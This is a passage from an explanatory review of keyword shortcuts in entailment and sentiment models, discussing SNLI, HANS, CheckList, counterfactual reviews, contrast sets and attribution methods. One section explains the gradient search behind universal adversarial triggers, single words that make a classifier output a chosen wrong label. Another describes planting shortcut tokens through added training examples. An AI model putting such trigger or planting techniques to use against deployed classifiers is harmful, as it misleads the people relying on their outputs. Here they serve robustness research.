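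InferSent correctly responded to "not", which was necessary here but not sufficient, as Joshi and colleagues define those terms. Its prediction was wrong because it didn't account for who was being compared with whom.

Dasgupta and colleagues then looked in SNLI for the source of these behaviors. They counted sentence pairs that contain "no", "not" or "n't", and pairs in which one sentence contains an antonym of a word in the other.

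| Cue in the pair | Pairs with the cue that are contradictions | Pairs with the cue that are entailments | Contradictions that have the cue | Entailments that have the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58.4% | 20.0% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Opposites | 61.2% | 18.0% | 12.2% | 3.5% |

Negation is a good sign of contradiction in SNLI, but a rare one. From these figures, the share of all pairs with a negation is

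0.033 × 0.333 / 0.584 ≈ 1.9%

A model that labeled all of these pairs "contradiction" would be wrong on 41.6% of that 1.9%, or 0.8% of the dataset. This rule would therefore lower a model's SNLI score by less than one point at most, so a model can score well on SNLI and still fail on the comparisons. But 1.9% of SNLI is more than 10,000 pairs, which is enough for a network to learn from.

Negation is even more strongly linked to contradiction when the two sentences share most of their words, as they do in the comparisons. Contradictions make up 24.8% of the 10,000 SNLI pairs with the most word overlap, but 60.0% of the pairs in that group that contain a negation.

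InferSent could have learned the correct rule. When Dasgupta and colleagues trained it from scratch on SNLI mixed with 40,000 comparisons, it classified nearly all of the held-out comparisons correctly without doing worse on SNLI. Its original training data had done little to teach it to use word order.

English also has many sentences in which "not" doesn't negate the main claim. In "They saw not one but three dolphins", it rules out only the number one, and in "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", she did feel betrayed. For *Not another Negation Benchmark*, Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022) took premises of this kind from a grammar of English and wrote 258 pairs (117 contradictions, 97 entailments and 44 neutral). They found the set harder for pretrained models than earlier negation tests. It has an advantage over the tautology tests because this use of "not" is normal English.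 But constructions such as "not two years ago" are also rare, and a model may get them wrong because it hasn't learned what they mean.

### Contradictions without a negation word

If a model has learned to look for certain words, it should also miss contradictions that lack them. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested this by changing a single word or short phrase in premises from SNLI's training set. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which counts as a contradiction under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions. The models had seen every replacement word in SNLI's training data.

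People find this test easier than SNLI, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%. But the accuracy of ESIM, a recurrent network that matches up the words of the two sentences, fell from 87.9% on SNLI to 65.6% on this test, and a simpler word-matching model fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. A rule that looked up the two words in WordNet, a database of word meanings, scored 85.8% without any training.

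ESIM's accuracy on a contradiction depended on whether it had seen the same two words in contradictions before, one in the premise and the other in the hypothesis.

| Training contradictions with the same word pair | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM got 96.1% of the sentence pairs with two colours right, since colours are common in photo captions, but only 3.3% of those with two planets. So it had largely learned which words exclude each other one pair at a time. It attached a label to particular words it had seen with that label, and had little basis for a prediction without them. This approach is often correct, and it isn't a keyword shortcut in the strict sense, because "blue" signals a contradiction only if the premise has another colour.

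Frequency may not fully explain the low scores. Words such as "Greek" and "Italian" have very similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, and a model that compares vectors may treat them as near-synonyms. The simpler model's accuracy fell from 46.2% for the least similar words to 20.2% for the most similar ones. Like ESIM, it did well on the small group of true synonyms, probably because it tended to predict entailment for any two sentences that differed by only one word.

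Naik and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced words in MNLI sentences with their opposites. None of the six models got more than 36.4% of the resulting contradictions right in the matched section. Of the pairs of opposites that both the best and the worst model recognised, 90% had appeared in training contradictions, compared with 57% of the pairs that both missed.

This particular weakness has largely gone. The best model that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned scored 97.9% on the test by Glockner and colleagues.

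Naik and colleagues also suspected that models treat "more than" and "less than" as cues for contradiction. In their test of numerical reasoning, a premise about 350 pounds of cement entails "less than 750 pounds". Two models made 4,337 errors in common. In 78% of these, they wrongly output "entailment". In most of the rest, they labelled an entailment containing one of the two phrases "contradiction". The suspicion is reasonable because crowd workers often used such phrases to write contradictions. But every entailed hypothesis in this test contains one of the phrases by design, so there are no entailments without them to compare, and the models may just have been bad at arithmetic.

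### One word in front of every hypothesis

The tests so far began with somebody's guess about which words might mislead a model. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, let a search find them. They looked for a single word t that, placed in front of any hypothesis h, makes the model output a chosen wrong label ỹ:

minimise over t: (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(pᵢ, t + hᵢ), ỹ )

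This is the formula for training with the roles changed. The model's weights stay fixed, and the search adjusts the added word. It starts with a neutral word such as "the", whose vector is e, and computes the average gradient g of the penalty with respect to that vector. It then picks the vocabulary word whose vector e′ gives the lowest value of

(e′ − e) · g

This estimates how much the swap would change the penalty. The search repeats these steps from the new word.

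For SNLI models, the search by Wallace and colleagues returned words already known from counts of annotation artifacts. Adding "nobody" to the front of the hypothesis cut ESIM's accuracy on entailments from 89.5% to 0.03%, and adding "never" cut it to 0.5%. "Nobody", which has the highest PMI for contradiction, also led the simpler word-matching model to label 99.4% of entailments "contradiction". Wallace and colleagues then tried other words with a high PMI for contradiction, without using the search. "No", "tv" and "naked" each cut the simpler model's accuracy on entailments to below 4%.

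These numbers are more extreme than any in the stress tests, but it is less clear that the models are wrong. Adding a tautology doesn't change the meaning of the hypothesis, but "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor" is not a sentence, and a reader who tried to repair it might well read it as a denial. The added word may also introduce a new claim. Adding "championship" reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailments to 0.8%, but a hypothesis that mentions a championship when the premise doesn't is arguably neutral.

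No single added word had much effect on contradictions, and the five most effective ones lowered ESIM's accuracy by only 8 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suggest that models rely on shared words to predict "entailment", and that one fixed word can't increase the overlap for every pair. They may be right, but a reader who took the added word as an extra claim would behave the same way, because adding a claim to a false statement doesn't make it true.

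A fall in accuracy is weak evidence by itself that a model relies on a keyword, because an arbitrary word can cause a similar fall. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) repeats the experiment on SNLI and reports that "nobody" lowered accuracy on entailments from 91.0% to 0.06%. But "sisters", a word from the random baseline with no obvious link to contradiction, lowered it to 0.6%.

The models' output labels are more informative than their accuracy. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) reports that "nobody" turned 96% of entailments into contradictions. With a random word, "diners", the most common output was "neutral", at 47%. So almost any stray word can stop a model from outputting "entailment", while a word that often occurs in contradictions pushes it towards "contradiction" in particular. The second effect is the one a keyword shortcut predicts,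 and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish it from the first.

### HANS tests overlap, not keywords

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed HANS to catch models that predict entailment whenever all the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise. A model following this rule would wrongly predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". HANS also tests two narrower versions of the rule, which apply only when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. It has 10,000 sentence pairs for each of the three versions, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them.

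Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, got nearly all the true entailments right but mostly scored below 10% on the half of the test where the premise did not entail the hypothesis. Crowd workers also found the test hard, but they scored about the same on both halves, 75% and 77%. Among the accurate models that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned, the best score was 98.9% when the hypothesis simply reused words from the premise, but only 70.3% when it was an unbroken stretch of the premise and 71.2% when it was a grammatical unit within it.

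HANS can't measure whether a model relies on keyword shortcuts, since a model could pass it and still output "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears. Many later studies nonetheless treat HANS as a general measure of whether a model relies on shortcuts.

A negation shortcut can keep a model from unlearning the overlap rule during training. McCoy and colleagues found only 261 MNLI training pairs that break the overlap rule. (Tu and colleagues count 727, presumably by a looser definition.) In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those 133 right by learning that a missing "not" means contradiction, and still apply the overlap rule to everything else.

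## How do sentiment models fail when a keyword appears out of context?

A sentiment model can misread a keyword in two ways. A word that expresses no opinion, such as a director's name, may shift the prediction towards a label. The model may also give an opinion word full weight even though the sentence cancels it, as with "great" in "I expected it to be great". Replacing the name with another can reveal the first error, but testing for the second requires keeping the word and changing the text around it.

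### Words that express no opinion

Wang and Culotta measured how much spurious words, as labelled by their two annotators, hurt the classifier on sentences where such a word points to the wrong label. They call these sentences the minority group, which includes negative sentences with "spielberg" and positive ones with "seagal". The majority group contains the sentences where the word points to the right label. They removed words from the classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious, and tracked its score on each group.

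The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive sentence above a random negative one, rose on the minority group by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 for Kindle book reviews. On the majority group it fell by about 20 points for both, and because that group was larger, the AUC on all the sentences together gradually fell. Only the words available to the classifier had changed, so those words must have caused much of the trouble in the minority group. The size of the effect is less certain, because a second classifier, trained on the annotators' labels, chose many of the words and sometimes picked genuine ones, such as "benefits".

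In their follow-up, Wang and Culotta give the weights behind some of their classifier's errors. It labelled "Really good movie" negative. The weights of "good" and "movie" nearly cancel, summing to −0.005, which on its own would mean a 49.9% probability of "positive". The word "really", whose weight they don't give, may therefore have decided the label. The error on "The dubbing was as good as I have seen" is easier to explain, since "dubbing" had a weight of −0.472, twice the size of the weight for "good".

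Part of the problem was that the classifier gave "good" too little weight. When Wang and Culotta retrained it on extra texts with the opinion words reversed, the weight of "good" tripled to 0.714 and that of "movie" shrank to 0.028. They then added up such changes over all the errors that retraining had corrected. In long reviews, stronger weights on opinion words contributed more than weaker weights on irrelevant words (1.89 against 0.73 per review). In single sentences from the same reviews, the weaker weights on irrelevant words contributed more (0.63 against 0.44). So an irrelevant word can mislead a model because the model has learned too little about the relevant ones.

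BERT has no single weight per word to inspect, so Wang and colleagues searched for its irrelevant keywords in three steps:

1. They collected the words that received the most attention when BERT formed its answer.
2. They kept those that mattered much more in one kind of review than in another. "Great" is important for both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" only for films.
3. They replaced each remaining word with near-synonyms and kept the words whose replacement changed the model's accuracy most.

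Changing "bread" to "loaf" in a review of a kitchen product switched the predicted sentiment from negative to positive, and changing "iPhone" to "ipod" in another review switched it from positive to negative. Three annotators then judged whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table shows how many did not and so counted as shortcuts.

| Reviews | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
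|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The shortcuts that annotators confirmed include "sitcom" for films, "patio" and "burgers" for restaurants, and brand names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex" for kitchen products. But two thirds of the words on the final list for films do affect the sentiment. The annotators also judged only the words, not the errors they cause, and a word that should not influence a prediction may still cause few errors.

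These words seem to have caused very few errors. The model correctly classified 99.15% of the kitchen reviews that contained them. Hiding the words during testing corrected 18% of its mistakes on those reviews, which alone would have raised accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.06. So hiding them must also have introduced new errors, roughly three for every five it corrected.

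Keywords explain little of the kitchen model's trouble with other subjects. The model scored 98.2% on electronics reviews but only 71.5% on film sentences, and retraining it with the keywords hidden raised the film score only to 72.8%.

In one of the same paper's opening examples, the classifier gave a negative label to a sentence praising the New York subway for being faster than buses and letting people travel "without being stuck in traffic". Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the phrase "New York Subway", but the model may instead have reacted to "stuck" and ignored "without".

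### Names of people and places

Names are the easiest irrelevant words to test, because a template can keep the rest of the sentence fixed. For *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short sentences made from eleven templates. One pair is "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "dad". Other sentences use first names common among African Americans or European Americans.

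The test covered 219 entries to a competition on the emotions in tweets. Of these, 36 predicted sentiment on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), and the rest rated the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness. Twenty-two of the 36 gave consistently higher scores to sentences about women, 9 to sentences about men, and 5 showed no significant difference. When the test compared names, 29 gave higher scores to sentences with European American names, 4 to sentences with African American names, and 3 showed no significant difference.

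The differences were mostly small. Among entries with a significant gender or race gap, the average gap was at most 0.03, though one entry's scores for a single pair of sentences differed by 0.34. With 1,584 gender comparisons per entry, even a very small, consistent difference is statistically significant.

An entry with no significant difference between genders could still be sensitive to individual words. In the anger task, the 12 entries that favoured neither gender had average gaps of about 0.04 in both directions, which cancelled out. The 21 entries that significantly favoured women had average gaps below 0.02. Most of the entries without a significant difference also did poorly on the ordinary tweets. A test of fairness between groups can therefore miss a model that reacts strongly but erratically to individual words.

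In sentences without an emotion word, such as "I saw Latoya in the market", the names had slightly more influence, and the gender gaps tended to be larger than in the full set.

The training tweets don't explain the common preference for European American names. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's own baseline learned only from single words in those tweets, and its scores differed by less than 0.002 between the two sets of names. In the sentiment task, it slightly favoured the African American names. Many of the other entries also used sentiment dictionaries or models pretrained on other text, which are a more likely source of the preference, though Kiritchenko and Mohammad don't identify the cause.

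Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested names on products that companies were selling. They introduced CheckList, a method for testing one language ability at a time, and applied it to the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon as well as to BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2. One kind of CheckList test changes a text in a way that shouldn't matter. The model fails if its label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. These are the failure rates on tweets to airlines:

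| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different place | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| A different person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| A different neutral word, such as "the" for "our" | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| A random link or username added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |

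Ribeiro and colleagues single out the systems' sensitivity to names and places. Google's service changed its label for a fifth of the tweets when a place name changed, for example from "Cuba" to "Canada". But the results for other changes suggest that much of this sensitivity was general instability. In all five systems, changing a person's name caused fewer failures than changing a neutral word, and only Google's service failed more often when places changed than with any other kind of change. An average over ordinary names could still hide a strong reaction to a few particular ones.

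The fine-tuned BERT reacted strongly to words for groups of people. It labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" negative whenever the identity word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". SST-2 has no neutral label, so the model had little training in making uncertain predictions, but nothing in the sentences justified either label. The three commercial services always labelled them neutral.

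### Opinion words without their context

CheckList also includes simple sentences in which something cancels or reverses an opinion word. The next table gives one example from each of six sets and the share of that set each system got wrong.

| Example | Correct label | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
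| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | positive | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty." | negative | 45.4% | 62.4% | 68.0% | 38.8% | 30.0% |
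| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | negative | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |

The systems usually interpreted opinion words correctly in plain sentences. On examples such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary", BERT and RoBERTa made almost no errors, Microsoft and Amazon failed on 4% or less, and Google failed on 15%. But the systems did not reliably take the rest of the sentence into account, especially when the cancelling word was far from the opinion word. BERT failed on 13.2% of sentences with "not" close to the opinion word, and on 74.0% when an unrelated remark, such as one about Tuesdays, separated the two.

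A system fails on the sentence about the plane if it outputs "negative", as it would if it counted "awful" and ignored "but it wasn't". On the sentence about the pilot, both "positive" and "neutral" count as failures. That rule is harsh, since someone who wouldn't call a pilot great may still think the pilot was all right. So the commercial services' near-total failure on that sentence doesn't show that they labeled it positive.

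"Not" also seems to act as a keyword. Amazon's service failed on 4.8% of neutral sentences such as "That is a private aircraft", but on 74.2% of negated ones such as "This aircraft is not private". Microsoft's failure rate rose from 0% to 40.4%, and Google's from 7.6% to 39.6%. Presumably the services treated "not" as a sign of complaint. BERT and RoBERTa failed on more than 95% of the negated sentences, but they also failed on most of the neutral ones, so their results are only weak evidence about negation.

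The models' scores on SST-2 did not reveal these failures. About 18% of the sentences in the SST-2 validation set contain a negation, and BERT and RoBERTa classified 91.5% and 93.9% of those correctly, only slightly below their overall accuracy of 92.7% and 94.8%. Film reviewers probably seldom write sentences like the ones in the table, and a long sentence usually has other words that indicate the sentiment.

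Some CheckList failures don't fit a keyword explanation. When Ribeiro and colleagues added a phrase such as "You are lame" to tweets, Google's service rated 34.6% of them noticeably more positive, although a model that only counted opinion words would have passed the test.

### Reviews rewritten to reverse their sentiment

CheckList's template sentences are short and artificial. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used real IMDB reviews and paid people to reverse the sentiment of each with as few changes as possible. A world that "is fantastic" became one that "is supposed to be fantastic". A "thoroughly captivating thriller-drama" became a "mind numbing" one, with "thriller-drama" in sarcastic quotation marks. Kaushik and colleagues split the originals and the revisions each into 1,707 training reviews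 and 488 test reviews, then trained each model on one training set and tested it on both test sets.

| Model | Trained on originals: originals | Trained on originals: revisions | Trained on revisions: originals | Trained on revisions: revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 51.0% | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% | 50.9% | 88.7% |
| BiLSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 62.5% | 89.1% |
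| LSTM with ELMo | 81.9% | 66.7% | 63.8% | 82.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

(The first two are simple classifiers that ignore word order. ELMo supplies pretrained word vectors that depend on the context.)

This test reverses the correlation between a word and a label, which is harsher than removing it. If "horror" appears mostly in negative originals and the editors leave it in, it appears mostly in positive revisions. A classifier that used only the unedited words would give both versions of a review the same label. If it got 60% of the originals right, it would get 40% of the revisions right.

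The two accuracies also give a minimum for how often a model assigned the same label to both versions in a pair. The support vector machine got 80.0% of the originals right and 51.0% of the revisions, so in at least 29.0% of the pairs it was right about the original and wrong about the revision. The correct labels for the two versions are opposite, so the model must have given both the same label in those pairs. For BERT, the minimum is 5.2%.

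Irrelevant words account for some of these failures. In the support vector machine, "romantic" was among the strongest predictors of a positive review and "horror" among the strongest predictors of a negative one. Kaushik and colleagues trained models on reviews with the edited passages deleted, leaving text that suited either label. Three of the models still classified 57.8% to 60.2% of full original reviews correctly, while BERT got 49.2%, no better than guessing.

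But the editors also left many opinion words in place and changed the words around them, as in "supposed to be fantastic". A model that counts "fantastic" as praise will misread that phrase even if it has learned nothing about genres. The drop in accuracy therefore includes both errors from genre associations and errors from reading opinion words without their context.

The revised reviews also read differently from ordinary ones. BERT could tell originals from revisions 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All five models did better when trained and tested on revisions than when trained and tested on originals, though the difference for the LSTM with ELMo was only 0.1 points. The revisions were probably easier to classify because people who have to reverse a review's sentiment in a few words choose obvious ones. The words they most often added to make a review positive include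 "great", "good", "best" and "amazing".

BERT's small drop may make it look slightly more robust than it is. The editors also changed ratings typed into the text, such as "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Ebert and colleagues found that BERT uses such ratings, and a model that used only the number would pass this test on reviews that contain a rating.

Training on more original reviews, about 19,000 in total, helped less than one might expect. The support vector machine reached 87.8% on originals but only 60.9% on revisions. BERT scored 93.2% and 88.3%, and the gap between its two scores barely changed.

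Wang and Culotta used the same rewritten reviews and also edited 500 sentences from Kindle reviews themselves. They tested a logistic regression and an LSTM that started from pretrained word vectors.

| Test data | Logistic regression: originals | Logistic regression: revisions | LSTM: originals | LSTM: revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole IMDB reviews | 81.6% | 61.5% | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Single sentences from them | 71.1% | 60.5% | 74.1% | 65.6% |
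| Kindle sentences | 88.8% | 51.4% | 90.8% | 64.2% |

On whole reviews, the logistic regression lost 20 points and the support vector machine lost 29, although both ignore word order and learned from the same reviews. The LSTM lost 11 points, and the BiLSTM, which started from random word vectors, lost 24. Pretrained vectors may explain the LSTM's smaller drop, but the two networks differ in other ways too. The size of the drop depends on the model as well as on the correlations in the reviews.

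### Where these failures stand in 2026

Names still influence newer models. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tested 16 open language models, from families such as Llama and Qwen, by swapping the names of politicians, countries and companies in their input. GPT-5.1 wrote the test sentences so that the wording determined the correct label, regardless of the name. The tasks included judging sentiment towards the named person, country or company, as well as credibility and financial risk.

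With all tasks combined, the models favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, Western countries over the Global South, and Western companies over others. Larger models had stronger biases, while instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) weakened them.

It is harder to tell how many labels the names changed. Elbouanani and colleagues score each name in each sentence as

δ = (s − μ) / σ

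where s is the model's average rating of the sentence with that name, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings across all names. A name that moves the rating from 0.90 to 0.91 can get the same δ as one that moves it from 0.3 to 0.8, if the other names vary less in the first sentence. The scores show which names a model favours, but not whether the preference is strong enough to cause errors.

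Broader tests also find that language models react to changes that shouldn't matter. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) tested models on tasks including sentiment and entailment, using 36 rules for how an answer should or shouldn't change when the input does. Models broke the rules in 18% of about 550,000 tests, and GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate at 14%. But the rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the rule, so the average depends on the choice of rules as much as on the models.

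Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, adapted CheckList's categories for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and found errors in both. They used only 50 chat messages for sentiment, and some of their test rules are doubtful. Their example of a negation test, from a set of factual questions, changes "common" to "not uncommon" and requires the answer to reverse, although the two mean nearly the same.

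Language models still often answer negated factual questions incorrectly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer after a question was negated in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by naming Madrid when asked what is not the capital of Spain. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested had near-perfect accuracy without a negation and much lower accuracy with one, although the negation changed the models' internal preference between the answers.

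Answering "Madrid" there is similar to reading "great" and missing the "not". But these rates may not apply to sentiment, where a model only has to recognise that "not good" is a complaint and doesn't have to find a new answer. None of these studies tests the leading models of late 2026 on CheckList's sentiment sentences. RoBERTa, a far smaller model, got 97.4% of sentences like "The food is not poor" right in 2020, so the longer sentences, which it still often got wrong, would be more useful to test.

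## How can a test show that the word caused the error?

The most direct way to test a suspected keyword is to take it out, keep everything that determines the correct label, and run the model again. If the classifier that misread the Spielberg review changes its answer to "negative" when the review names another director, the error depended on the name. One swap is weak evidence, because models also change their labels after arbitrary edits. A careful test would try several names and compare the results with those from changing another irrelevant word.

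This is easy for names but hard for words such as "not" and "great", which help determine the correct label. Researchers have often relied on less direct evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only score | The hypotheses in a dataset contain clues to the label | Whether a model that sees both sentences uses those clues |
| Lower accuracy on altered text | Something the model learned does not carry over to the new text | Which of the changes caused the errors |
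| Attribution scores | Which words influenced an output most, by one definition of influence | Whether the model was wrong to use them |
| Contrast sets | The model misses edits that change the correct label | Which of the unchanged words kept its answer the same |
| Removing the word but not the meaning | The output depends on the word more than the correct answer requires | Whether the edit changed anything else |

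### Clues in the data and use by the model

A hypothesis-only classifier is a different model from the one being tested. It sees only the hypothesis, so it has to use whatever clues the hypothesis contains. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare it to a person who has to learn a task from incomplete examples. That person would learn to rely on such clues, but might have learned the task properly from complete examples.

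Researchers tested this on RoBERTa-base, which scored 70% on SNLI when trained on hypotheses alone and 91% when trained on both sentences. They selected test pairs that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting classifier had labelled correctly, because those hypotheses probably contained clues to the label. Then they rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis alone. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she walks an ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed, but it still contains any word that suggested "contradiction".

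The 300 edited SNLI pairs include 50 for each possible change of label. The model trained on both sentences got these shares right:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would mostly repeat the old label and get nearly everything wrong. A classifier that counted words and short phrases in both sentences did just that, scoring 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score means a model might ignore the premise, but doesn't prove that it does.

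The 90% figure is the most informative about keywords. RoBERTa labeled nearly all of these hypotheses as entailed once the premise supported them, even though they had looked like contradictions. The 42% is the exception. Words typical of neutral hypotheses, such as "sad" or "because", may have kept the model from predicting entailment, but it may also be hard to recognize that a premise entails an invented detail.

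Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test without hand-written edits in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They took pairs that a model had labelled "entailment" or "contradiction" and replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset. Two unrelated sentences should be labelled neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. The 12 models fine-tuned on MNLI changed their answer in only 46.9% to 81.8% of cases. On RTE, a smaller entailment dataset whose hypotheses reveal much less about the label, the figure was 97% to 100%.

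Strong clues in the data did not always lead to this behaviour. In reading comprehension, models trained on only part of the input scored 32 to 71 points higher than a baseline that always gives the most common answer, yet models trained on the full input changed their answers more than 95% of the time after a swap.

The two studies report similar numbers for entailment, though they seem to disagree. RoBERTa-base changed its answer for 73.4% of the MNLI pairs with a random premise, and it got 73% of the edited SNLI pairs right. The first measure counts any change, while the second requires the correct new label. Still, both suggest that the model usually takes the premise into account, which Srikanth and Rudinger emphasise, but sometimes doesn't, which Elazar and colleagues emphasise.

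An unchanged answer after a swap doesn't prove that the model ignored the premise, because the model may have compared the new premise with the hypothesis and judged them contradictory. That judgment is often correct in SNLI, where both captions describe the same scene. Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out for this reason, after finding that only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked were neutral. A model that relies on lexical overlap would also pass the test easily, since a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. Neither study identifies the word responsible when a model fails.

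### Changing the answer and leaving the clues

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned such edits into a general method. A contrast set is a group of texts close to one test example, usually with a different correct label. People who know the dataset well write these texts, keeping the edits small so that most of the misleading patterns stay in place. They don't choose edits by looking at a model's mistakes, because that would tailor the test to one model. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it labels the original and every edited version correctly.

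For IMDB, the set consists of 488 reviews, each with one rewritten version that reverses the sentiment. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the rewritten versions. On a sample, people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the rewritten versions, so the rewritten reviews weren't harder to understand.

BERT was consistent on 77.8% of the pairs, meaning that it labeled both versions correctly, and it made at least one error on the other 22.2%. It misread 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the rewrites. If those errors never fell on the same pair, 22.0% of the pairs would contain one, so BERT almost never got both versions wrong. When it failed, it nearly always gave both versions the same label, even though their sentiments were opposite.

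In those pairs, either something in the unchanged text kept BERT's answer the same, or BERT gave too little weight to what had changed. The score can't show which explanation is right or which word was responsible. One of the original negative reviews calls the film's premise "promising" and says that "offbeat humour abounds" before concluding that it all "fails miserably". A model that labelled this review positive might have relied on either piece of praise, or given too little weight to the verdict. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that failing one reveals a fault but passing one doesn't rule out faults elsewhere.

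Edited pairs can test a particular keyword only if every edit keeps that keyword. To test "sleeping" in SNLI, for instance, someone would have to write entailments that contain the word, because the original data has almost none. This requirement matters when a language model writes the edits. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes 3,000 SNLI pairs that Gemini 1.5 Pro made from 1,500 originals, with a manual check of 10%. Gemini edited the hypotheses, which contain the keywords. If it turned an entailment into a contradiction by adding "not", a model with a negation shortcut would get the new pair right.

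### What attribution scores can prove

Attribution methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients single out words, but they often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four methods applied to the same BERT output for a film-review sentence containing "eastwood". One gave the name the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. Someone who suspected a shortcut based on names could find evidence for or against it in these results.

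To find out which methods to trust, the researchers planted shortcuts by adding training examples in which a new, meaningless token, or the order of two such tokens, determined the label. BERT then scored almost 100% on test reviews whose labels followed the planted rule, while a BERT without the extra training scored 50%. So the planted tokens must have mattered most, and a good method should rank them first. The table shows how often the top-ranked token, or the top two for an ordered pair, were planted.

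| Method, applied to BERT | SST-2, one token | IMDB, one token | IMDB, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient for each token | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 98% | 99% | 71% |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from mask tokens | 71% | 99% | 61% |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from zeros | 29% | 59% | 50% |

The simplest method did best here, though it did much worse on some datasets when applied to an LSTM, an older recurrent network. It measures how sensitive the output is to a token but not which label the token favours. Integrated Gradients did badly when it started from zeros. Mengnan Du, Manjunatha and colleagues also started from zeros in their MNLI analysis, but they combined the scores differently.

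Natural keywords are probably harder to find than planted ones, because a planted token determines the label by itself, while a word like "Spielberg" is one influence among many. Even a perfect attribution method would give "great" a high score in a review that the model classified correctly, so attribution is more useful for choosing which words to test than for deciding whether a word caused an error.

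### UNMASK, step by step

Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to get from a correlation in the data to a causal test without anyone having to guess the keywords. On MNLI it works like this:

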